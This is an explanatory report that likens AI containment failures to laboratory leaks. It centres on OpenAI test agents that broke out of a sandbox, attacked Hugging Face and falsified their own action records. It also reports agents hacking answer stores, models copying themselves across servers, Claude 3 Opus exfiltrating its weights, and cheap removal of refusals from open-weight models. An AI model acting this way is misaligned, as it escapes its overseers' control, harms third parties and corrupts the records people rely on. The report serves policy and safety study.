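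Some agents also falsified the record of their own actions. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications were all small and apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Investigators depend on these records, so if agents became good at altering them, a company might not be able to tell what had escaped or how.

METR took no payment, but its investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the period and could remove confidential details from the published text, although METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

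It is hard to say how often models escape containment. The day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI had disclosed another breakout, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In that case, a model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but the lack of disclosures from other companies is weak evidence that their models stayed contained.

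### How far this resembles a laboratory leak

The incident closely resembles a laboratory escape in two ways. It was an accident during deliberately risky work, and nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company. It was also detected late. Staff saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the tests either continued or soon resumed, and an outside company was the first to stop the attack. Similarly, officials declared the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak near Pirbright over while an infected farm was still undiscovered.

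Unlike the germs, the AI agents helped break their own containment. At Sverdlovsk someone took out a filter and did not replace it, and at Pirbright a drain was damaged. OpenAI's environment had weak points too, such as the shared server, but the agents searched for them, and when OpenAI closed one route they found another within about a day. AI is harder to contain than a germ in this respect. A laboratory that can hold one strain of anthrax can probably hold the next, but a sandbox that holds this year's model may not hold a model that is better at finding flaws.

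No model weights appear to have left OpenAI during the break-in. This is an inference from OpenAI's account, which lists credentials, source code and test data that the agents took from Hugging Face but describes no copy of a model's weights leaving OpenAI. It is unclear whether the agents could have taken any weights if they had tried. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but they put their efforts into the test.

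The agents therefore ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and controlled Hugging Face's machines from a distance. The small programs they installed there only fetched instructions and sent back results. This made the episode much easier to end than an outbreak of a virus, which no health authority can switch off. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The activity continued inside OpenAI until staff stopped the tests on 19 and 20 July. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with that family of models and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

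Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under American computer-crime law, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, an experimental program that a graduate student released in 1988. The two may be similar legally, but they differ a great deal in practice because the worm copied itself between computers, so switching off the first machine would not have stopped it. The laboratory escape at Sverdlovsk is a closer match to the OpenAI incident than the SARS or flu escapes, since the anthrax harmed people outside the plant but they did not pass it on.

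Inside OpenAI, however, a habit and a set of tools did spread from one agent to another, rather like an infection picked up from a dirty surface. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. But OpenAI had started all of its tens of thousands of agents itself, so the spread could not continue once it stopped starting them.

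### Gain-of-function research and dangerous tests

In the best-known gain-of-function experiments, made public in 2011, two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics said that a leak, or someone who copied the published method, could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to help prevent. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, with a special review for the riskiest proposals.

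Tests such as ExploitGym also bring out a dangerous ability in order to study it, which is why commentators such as Borelli connect them to the ferret experiments. But the ferret experiments created particular viruses that would probably never have existed otherwise, while OpenAI's models would have been about as good at hacking without ExploitGym, and OpenAI would have known less about that ability.

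Training is a better match for gain-of-function research, because it creates the ability. OpenAI deliberately trained its research model for persistence and teamwork, and unintentionally rewarded it for probing the systems around it. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a high score. In a later review, OpenAI found that such probing had become more common as one of the training runs went on.

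Not every incident that people call a lab leak involved a breakout. Borelli's article in the Washington Examiner cites an episode in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out unauthorised attacks and invented fake people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran that test with internet access switched on. The model went far beyond its task, but it did not have to break out of containment.

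The main argument for such tests is that companies need them to choose safeguards. A scheme like Anthropic's requires them because it bases the level of protection on what the model can do. The tests also have to run without the usual refusals, because a refusal to hack shows little about what the model could do for someone who got around its training. OpenAI adds that other companies' models, including open-weight ones, will soon have similar abilities, so defenders benefit from an early warning. The July incident exposed several previously unknown flaws in widely available software, which OpenAI reported to the developer.

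Critics mostly object to the test conditions. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026), security expert Junade Ali pointed out that OpenAI had given an agent built for attack an indirect connection to the internet. Berkeley professor Deirdre Mulligan asked what the risks are "if this is the only way these tests can be configured".

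After the incident, OpenAI put each job in its own virtual machine, at first blocked all outgoing network access, and removed the shared server from its test environment. It also planned to monitor the agents' reasoning more closely. None of these measures makes a model refuse to hack the software it is supposed to hack. OpenAI had run the tests without the review system it offers customers, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, that system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

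Adding OpenAI's usual product instructions and harness also made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. However, instructions to behave cautiously might change the result the test is meant to measure. This is hardly a concern with a monitor that steps in only when an agent leaves its target.

AI companies can keep testing their models' hacking abilities, but there is a strong case for doing so under stricter conditions. Biologists add precautions as their work becomes more dangerous. OpenAI isolated its hacking tests from the internet, but otherwise ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies for ordinary customers. It acknowledged, however, that its new controls would slow its research.

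### Who has to report an escape

The reports that American laboratories send to the CDC are useful because most of them cover failures that hurt nobody. The new American state laws on AI have similar aims:

- California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. They do not have to tell the public.
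- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will then have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large developers will need an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state.

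KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the July incident, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. This is a journalist's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but regulators could not enforce that requirement until August 2026, and it is unclear whether it applies to a test inside a company. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July therefore seems to have been voluntary, at least under American law.

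Congress may repeat California's exemption. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for it. The bill would require reports of certain events, including a loss of control, but only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The bill might not have required anyone to report the incident it cites, perhaps because the draft dates from 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. Exempting tests makes sense if a simulated attack stays inside the simulation, but much less sense once the agents have reached somebody else's servers.

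METR has made a different proposal, The Decoder reported. It wants companies to log all incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. This is closer to laboratory practice because near misses would also be logged.

Reporting deadlines would have made little difference to the announcement in July, since OpenAI went public two days after its alarm, but they might have mattered earlier. OpenAI knew by 5 July that its package server had been broken into at administrator level during a test. If a 72-hour reporting rule had covered that discovery, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

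## How do copies of a model get out, and can they be recalled?

No copy of a model's weights seems to have left OpenAI in July 2026, but anyone can download the weights of many other models. Most copies now in circulation got out because a developer published them, and very few of the known cases were leaks or thefts.

### Release, leak and theft

Developers of open-weight models usually publish them on the hosting site Hugging Face. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models there by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Elsewhere they put the total above 3 billion, so the count is rough. The number of downloads also doesn't show how many users there are, because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, and a company may download a model once and run its whole service from that copy.

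Releasing a model for anyone to download is unlike any laboratory leak, because laboratories do not send live pathogens to anyone who asks. The closest biological case is probably the Cutter polio vaccine, but Cutter did not know that it was selling live virus, and it could recall the unused vials once children fell ill, whereas a developer cannot recall downloaded copies of a model.

The best-known leak was of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA in February and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted them on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a BitTorrent download. People downloading a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others. This is about as close as the spread of a model has come to contagion, although each recipient still had to decide to download it. Meta asked websites to take copies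 down, but the file stayed available. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

Sharing weights with many trusted people is risky even if nearly all of them deserve the trust. If a developer gives the weights to 1,000 people, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A smaller group is safer, but one person can still leak the weights. In January 2024 a model belonging to the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

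It is harder to tell how often thieves take weights. No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that there were no thefts, since a careful thief leaves few traces and a company that finds some may keep quiet. The Anthropic leak that Fortune (2026) reported in March involved the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The code might help a sophisticated attacker work around safeguards, but it doesn't contain the model.

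In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a report that sets out five levels of security for protecting model weights from different kinds of attacker. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading AI companies are at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not attackers with greater resources. If so, a hostile government might well be able to steal a frontier model. It would probably keep the copy to itself, so the theft would give the capability to one more actor, whereas publishing the weights would give it to everyone with the hardware to run them.

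### Why nobody can recall a published copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which customers used through the company's servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later in 2025. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release.

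Released models are hard to recall partly because every copy works as well as the original, so removing the original from the internet makes no difference to anyone who already has a copy. A copy can also sit for years on a disconnected hard drive, where no internet search will find it. The software that runs an open-weight model does not have to contact the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot install it on other people's machines or switch the old version off.

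A virus that circulates among people dies out if it stops finding new hosts. Health workers ended the SARS epidemic this way, but laboratories still had the virus in their freezers. A file of weights is more like the frozen stock than the circulating virus. Isolation and quarantine can't eliminate frozen stock. Someone has to know it exists, find it and destroy it.

Tracking down every stored sample of a pathogen is hard. Governments agreed to keep the world's remaining smallpox virus in just two laboratories, but forgotten vials turned up near Washington in 2014. Tracking down every copy of a model that people have downloaded millions of times would be hopeless. An escaped pathogen can often be recalled, but published weights almost never can, for reasons that have nothing to do with infection.

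Casper and colleagues accept that a developer can still make a model much less accessible by withdrawing it from the sites that offer it, though this does not reliably stop people from sharing existing copies. Licences give developers less control. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, mention allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

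People also lose interest in old models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of Hugging Face and found that models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate share of downloads. But many of those downloads were made automatically by outdated software, without anyone making real use of the models. To measure popularity, they therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. By this reasoning, the LLaMA leak is permanent but no longer matters much, because better models are free. But if an old model could do something truly dangerous, its copies would still be able to do it.

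### Why built-in refusals do not hold

The filters and account checks on a developer's servers do not apply to someone who has downloaded the model. The only safeguards that come with the file are the refusals the developer trained into the model.

Those refusals are as easy to change as anything else in the weights. Users of open-weight models routinely fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on examples of the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing. This takes far less computing than the original training, because the model already has its knowledge of language, science and programming and only has to learn to use it in more cases.

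*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on what releasing model weights could mean for biological weapons. The researchers recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pose as terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. Participants openly stated this goal to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's ordinary version and one with extra training to remove its refusals. The researchers chose the 1918 virus because people now have enough immunity to related strains that it would probably fail to spread.

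The ordinary version almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the information needed in one to three hours, though one came very close. The altered version also made things up, including references to nonexistent papers, which slowed people down. Removing the refusals cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million in computing to train the original.

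The experiment is good evidence that removing a model's refusals costs little money. It is weaker evidence of the danger, because no group used web searches alone, so it doesn't show how much the model added to what a determined person could have found without it. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards. This forecast depends on whether anyone can build safeguards that survive retraining.

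So far nobody has found a reliable way to stop people from removing an open-weight model's refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine removal methods on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each pairing of model and method, they searched through 40 settings, as a determined attacker might. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. They excluded any result where the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a compliant model that has lost much of its ability poses little threat. All 21 models, including the hardened ones, could be made to score above 0.74 for compliance.

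Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred retraining steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Even a model that resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only a few minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

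A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. An attacker who retrains the model then has to supply the knowledge rather than just remove a refusal. Casper and colleagues, some of whom developed one such filter, report that it used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model and greatly reduced what the model knew about biological threats. But another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. A filtered model can also answer dangerous questions if the user gives it a textbook to read. And it is unclear how filtering could work for hacking, because defending a computer system takes much the same knowledge as attacking it.

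For now, a developer should assume that if a model can do something, somebody will soon have a version that does it without refusing. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and her co-authors report that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI anticipated this and trained gpt-oss for malicious tasks itself before publishing it. It concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already get. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The test has to happen before release to change the outcome, because no developer can recall a published model.

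### Do models mutate as they spread?

Once a model is public, people adapt it, and others adapt the adaptations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, spanning five generations. The study used data on 1.86 million models to examine whether traits pass down these family trees as genes do in organisms that reproduce asexually.

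Models from the same family are more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, two models fine-tuned from the same parent, turned out to be more like each other than like the parent. Random mutation should produce the opposite. If each child changes 10% of its traits at random, it shares 90% with its parent, but two siblings have both kept a given trait only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. They should therefore usually be less like each other than like the parent. For siblings to be more like each other, they must be changing in the same direction.

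The researchers compared the text that describes each model, such as its licence, languages and purpose, and not the models' weights or behaviour. Some of the resemblance between siblings may therefore come from how models are documented. For instance, a fine-tuned model's description normally names its parent, so siblings share an entry that the parent lacks.

The licence changed in about 15% of some 320,000 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering of licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Some of the changes may have broken the terms of the original licence. A developer who relies on a licence to prevent misuse therefore has to expect the restriction to disappear from some of the model's descendants.

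Mutations in a virus arise whether or not they help it, and natural selection then favours the ones that spread. The COVID-19 virus produced Omicron this way, without anyone intending it. A model changes when someone retrains it, usually for a purpose, and not merely because people copy it. Adapting a model is therefore more like breeding dogs or, when someone removes its safeguards, like gain-of-function research.

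Unplanned changes, which resemble mutations, are a partial exception. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage. But such a change does not help the model spread unless people happen to prefer the altered version, so there is no reason to expect models to become more dangerous just because many people copy and modify them.

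### What a copy needs before it can do anything

Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. Moonshot stored most of them in a compact format that uses about four bits, or half a byte, for each:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Some of the numbers take more space, which brings the total to about 1.56 terabytes. An ordinary two-terabyte hard drive can hold that, and downloading it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours.

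Running the model takes far more hardware. To answer at a useful speed, a computer normally has to keep all the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips, plus working space for the conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight comparable chips from AMD. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight have about 2.3 terabytes, which fits the weights and leaves about 0.7 terabytes of working space. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of the model.

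People who don't own such chips can rent them. The day after the weights came out, the cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total. That is about $1,500 a day, or $46,000 for a month of continuous use. Each H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could use about 22 kilowatts.

Tom's Hardware concluded that few organisations could run the model at scale. That limits anyone who wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies at once, but it is a much weaker obstacle to a criminal gang that needs one copy for a week, which would cost about $11,000 at Hyperstack's price.

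Cheaper equipment may also work. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post by a Hugging Face user, proposes using second-hand servers with large amounts of ordinary memory. Part of Kimi K3 is divided into 896 sections called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each word or piece of a word. This reduces the computation needed, so a slower machine might be able to run it. The post does not carefully test the idea, and such a setup would presumably be much slower than eight new chips.

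Hardware hardly limits who can run small models. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in the same compact way, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of downloads, so the billions of downloads are a poor guide to how many people can use anything close to a frontier model.

Copies of a model's weights are dormant, however many there are, until someone loads them onto suitable hardware and gives them a task. Anthrax spores can lie dormant too, but a person who breathes them in supplies everything they need without meaning to. To run a model, someone has to find and pay for computing power and start the program, unless an AI can do all this itself.

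Governments and companies can intervene where models are hosted and run, whereas nobody controls the air that carries a disease. Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face the main global platform for sharing open weights. They found that 2,875 of the 851,000 models they analysed, about a third of one percent, accounted for almost half of all its downloads. A hosting site could therefore cover a large share of downloads by checking a manageable number of popular models for missing safeguards. People who run very large models mostly depend on specialised chips, which are in limited supply, and a cloud company can close the account of anyone who rents them.

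None of these controls is complete. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites can struggle to identify models that break the sites' rules, and users who find a model blocked on Hugging Face can try another site, such as ModelScope, or use BitTorrent. If Hugging Face stopped supplying Kimi K3, every existing copy would remain, although anyone with a copy would still need somewhere to run it.

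## Can an AI spread by itself, as a virus does?

A virus needs a host cell to reproduce, but it can spread without anyone's deliberate help. The cell's machinery builds new copies, and the infected person may pass some on just by breathing near other people. An AI model normally depends on people to download it, find a computer for it and start it.

An AI agent might be able to do those jobs instead, since they mostly consist of typing commands. In tests published in 2026, agents broke into computers that researchers had set up for the purpose and installed working copies of open-weight models on them. Some of the copies then did the same to other test computers. Nobody appears to have seen an AI spread this way outside of tests.

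### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration by an insider, which people tend to confuse. Breaking in means getting into a system without permission, as human hackers do. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke out of their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, so the first two have already happened. In October, Sourbut still considered full escape and infiltration hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

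Full escape is the closest of the four to an infection, because the AI would be running on computers its developer can't switch off. The July agents ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) notes that the official reports do not suggest that any of them made a full copy of itself.

Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, mentions a Chinese AI agent that secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Some readers doubted the story, partly because the passage describing the incident looked as if an AI had written it. Even if the story is true, the agent had found a possible source of money, which is only one part of what it would need to spread.

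### What an AI would need

To keep spreading without help, each copy of an AI would have to do four things:

- **Obtain the weights.** This is hard for a model whose developer guards the file and trivial for an open-weight model.
- **Obtain computing power,** either by breaking into suitable computers or by renting them.
- **Install a working copy** of the model and its harness.
- **Persist** long enough to make further copies before somebody removes it.

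A virus gets the second and third from its host, but an AI has to arrange them itself, on a machine whose owner probably wants to use it for something else.

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. Researchers have since measured parts of it, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, copied itself in 70% of attempts, but they had given it direct access to the destination computer.

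RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published the same year, tests all four abilities with 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the families when it had ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once.

That result makes self-replication look easier than it was. The tasks were separate, but an AI that spreads has to complete every step in sequence. If it succeeds at each of four steps 70% of the time, it completes all four only 24% of the time (0.7^4). An intruder also may not get ten tries.

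### Agents that copied models onto other computers

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence. They gave an agent one instruction, which was to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of a model there. The server ran a web application with a single, fairly simple security flaw. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

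The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models can't do this, because their weights stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the researchers had them copy a Qwen model instead. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it copied | Successful copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
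| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Most of Claude's improvement came from getting better at moving a very large file and getting complicated software to run, rather than at hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight and had a working copy at the end of two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of its 36 runs and had a working copy at the end of 29. Developers want their models to be good at handling large files and complicated software, so they are unlikely to hold these abilities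 back to prevent self-replication.

Refusals considerably reduced the number of successes. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. But the models refused inconsistently, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

An outbreak needs copies that make further copies. In one series of tests, the researchers took computers that an agent had set up. They had the copies on those computers attack a second server, then did the same with a third. The success rate was 9% at the second step (10 of 114 runs) and 6% at the third (6 of 94, without refusals).

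The researchers also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. The run proves that an unassisted chain is possible, but one successful chain can't show how often this would happen.

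These servers were much easier targets than most real ones. They lacked the usual defensive software, their login details were unusually easy to find, and they had chips powerful enough to run the model. The agents also knew which server to attack, so the experiment did not test whether they could find vulnerable servers with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild.

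On the other hand, the team did little to tune the software around the models, and by December 2026 several of the models had more capable successors. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, matched GPT-5.4's success rate while running on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

In some runs, the agent worked out that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of copying the weights from the first computer. Nobody had suggested this. An AI whose weights are openly available therefore only has to get a set of instructions onto the next computer, which can then download the weights.

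### Would an AI try to spread?

The ability to self-replicate matters less if no AI tries to use it. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's measure of this ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication.

Researchers have provoked AI models into trying to copy themselves. In one experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When later given an opportunity to copy out its own weights, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another experiment, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. These results are good evidence that some models will try in the right circumstances, but weak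 evidence about how often those circumstances arise.

The July incident is weak evidence the other way. The agents had wide access to OpenAI's systems, yet they spent their time on the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant that the agents had greatly overstepped OpenAI's intentions, and not that a model had come to want to do harm.

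An AI doesn't need to want to spread if a person tells it to, as the Palisade researchers did. Criminals and governments already use self-copying worms, and an AI could make these worms more adaptable.

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post, notes that most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control, while someone running an open-weight model may take no precautions. Researchers who talked to the post's author were less worried, because they expected dangerous behaviour to appear first inside the leading companies, giving everyone else time to react. The post replies that those companies might keep quiet about it, and that others might keep releasing open-weight models anyway. OpenAI seems to have disclosed the July breakout voluntarily, so companies do not always keep quiet, but others could still release open-weight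 models after such a disclosure.

Models have become better at replicating themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI now give this ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3 protections. In 2024 it made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those protections, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so the ability no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

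### When copies would multiply

Suppose each copy of an AI takes over b new computers a day, and defenders remove copies at a rate of d a day. If there are N copies, then b × N appear each day and d × N disappear, so the population changes like this:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d) × t), where t is the time in days

A copy lasts 1/d days on average, so it makes b/d further copies before defenders remove it. The population grows only if b/d is greater than 1. This ratio is equivalent to R in an epidemic.

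If ten copies each gain a new computer every five days, b is 0.2 per day. If defenders need ten days on average to remove a copy, d is 0.1 per day and b/d is 2. The number of copies then doubles about every seven days and reaches about 200 after 30 days.

Now suppose that defenders remove copies after two days on average and everything else stays the same, including the AI's ability to copy itself. Then d is 0.5 and b/d is 0.4. The original ten copies lead to about seven more before all the copies are gone.

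Even when b/d is above 1, a population can die out by luck, as a flu virus can when a single laboratory worker catches it. In this model, the chance that a population starting from one copy dies out is d/b. If b/d is 2, that chance is 50%. For a population starting from ten copies, it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

The Palisade results allow a rough estimate of b. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If a copy made one attempt an hour and 9% of attempts succeeded, b would be 24 × 0.09, or about 2.2 a day. To stop the copies from multiplying, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 11 hours. Air and colleagues cite a report in which the median time for a company to detect an intrusion was ten days. If removal took that long on average, b/d would be about 22.

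That would be frightening, but it assumes that every copy already has a suitable computer to attack. If finding each one took a month, b could not be higher than about 0.03, and if copies were removed within ten days, b/d would be only 0.3. The answer depends mostly on how quickly an AI could find computers it can break into and run on, a step the researchers left out. An AI would also run short of such computers as it spread, just as an epidemic slows when most people have already had the disease.

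### Why the rates may not stay fixed

The formula treats b and d as constants. In real epidemics both rates change, because people change their habits and viruses mutate, but they often hold steady for long enough to make useful forecasts. The rates for an AI might not hold steady for that long.

**Some copies may be harder to find.** An outbreak can then grow even if b divided by the average d is below 1. Imagine 100 copies, each with a b of 0.2 a day. Defenders remove 90 of them at a rate of 0.5 a day, but the other ten are well hidden and are removed at a rate of only 0.05. Suppose also that new copies are as well hidden as the ones that made them. At the start, b divided by the average d is about 0.44, and the total falls to about 40 within a week. But the hidden copies keep multiplying, and by day 20 there are about 200 of them.

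By the same arithmetic, any inherited trait that helps copies spread becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it. Chassang simulated 100 farms, each run by an AI agent with a short written constitution. In every round, the agents decided how much of their beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. All the agents in a run began with a rule to give humans at least half, but those that gave less expanded faster. Under the first three constitutions, average alignment had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 of 100 rounds. Alignment also declined, though by less, under a fourth constitution that made agents base their generosity and choice of trading partners on how others behaved.

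Chassang built a lot of mutation and turnover into the simulation to speed it up, so it is not a forecast of how fast real AIs would drift. But it illustrates a risk of self-replication that does not arise when people decide which models to copy.

**An AI that earns money could rent computers instead of having to find vulnerable ones.** At the prices Air and colleagues give, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to pay for its own chip, and more to pay for a second copy. Renting would also reduce d, because there would be no break-in for the computer's owner to discover, though the cloud company could still close the account.

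**An AI could respond to what defenders do.** An ordinary worm that relies on one flaw stops spreading once everyone has fixed it. In the Palisade chain, the agent had to find a different flaw on each of the three servers, so fixing one of those flaws everywhere would have stopped the chain only until a copy found another way in. A virus can get around a vaccine too, but only after a useful mutation occurs. An AI might also stop copying itself while people were looking for it, so a month without new copies would be much weaker evidence that the spread had ended than a month without new cases of SARS.

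A post called *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a role-playing exercise in Washington that ended with the AI openly going rogue. The players shut it down internationally and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months. By then an AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. The exercise assumed an AI far more capable than its opponents, so it illustrates the problem but isn't much evidence about how likely it is.

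### What spreads from agent to agent

An AI can also influence other AIs without copying itself. In July, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board. It is hard to tell from one incident how much of this was imitation, because the agents were similar models with similar problems.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested imitation directly through 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct solution would always fail. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish properly. An agent cheated if it got the faulty test to pass anyway, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

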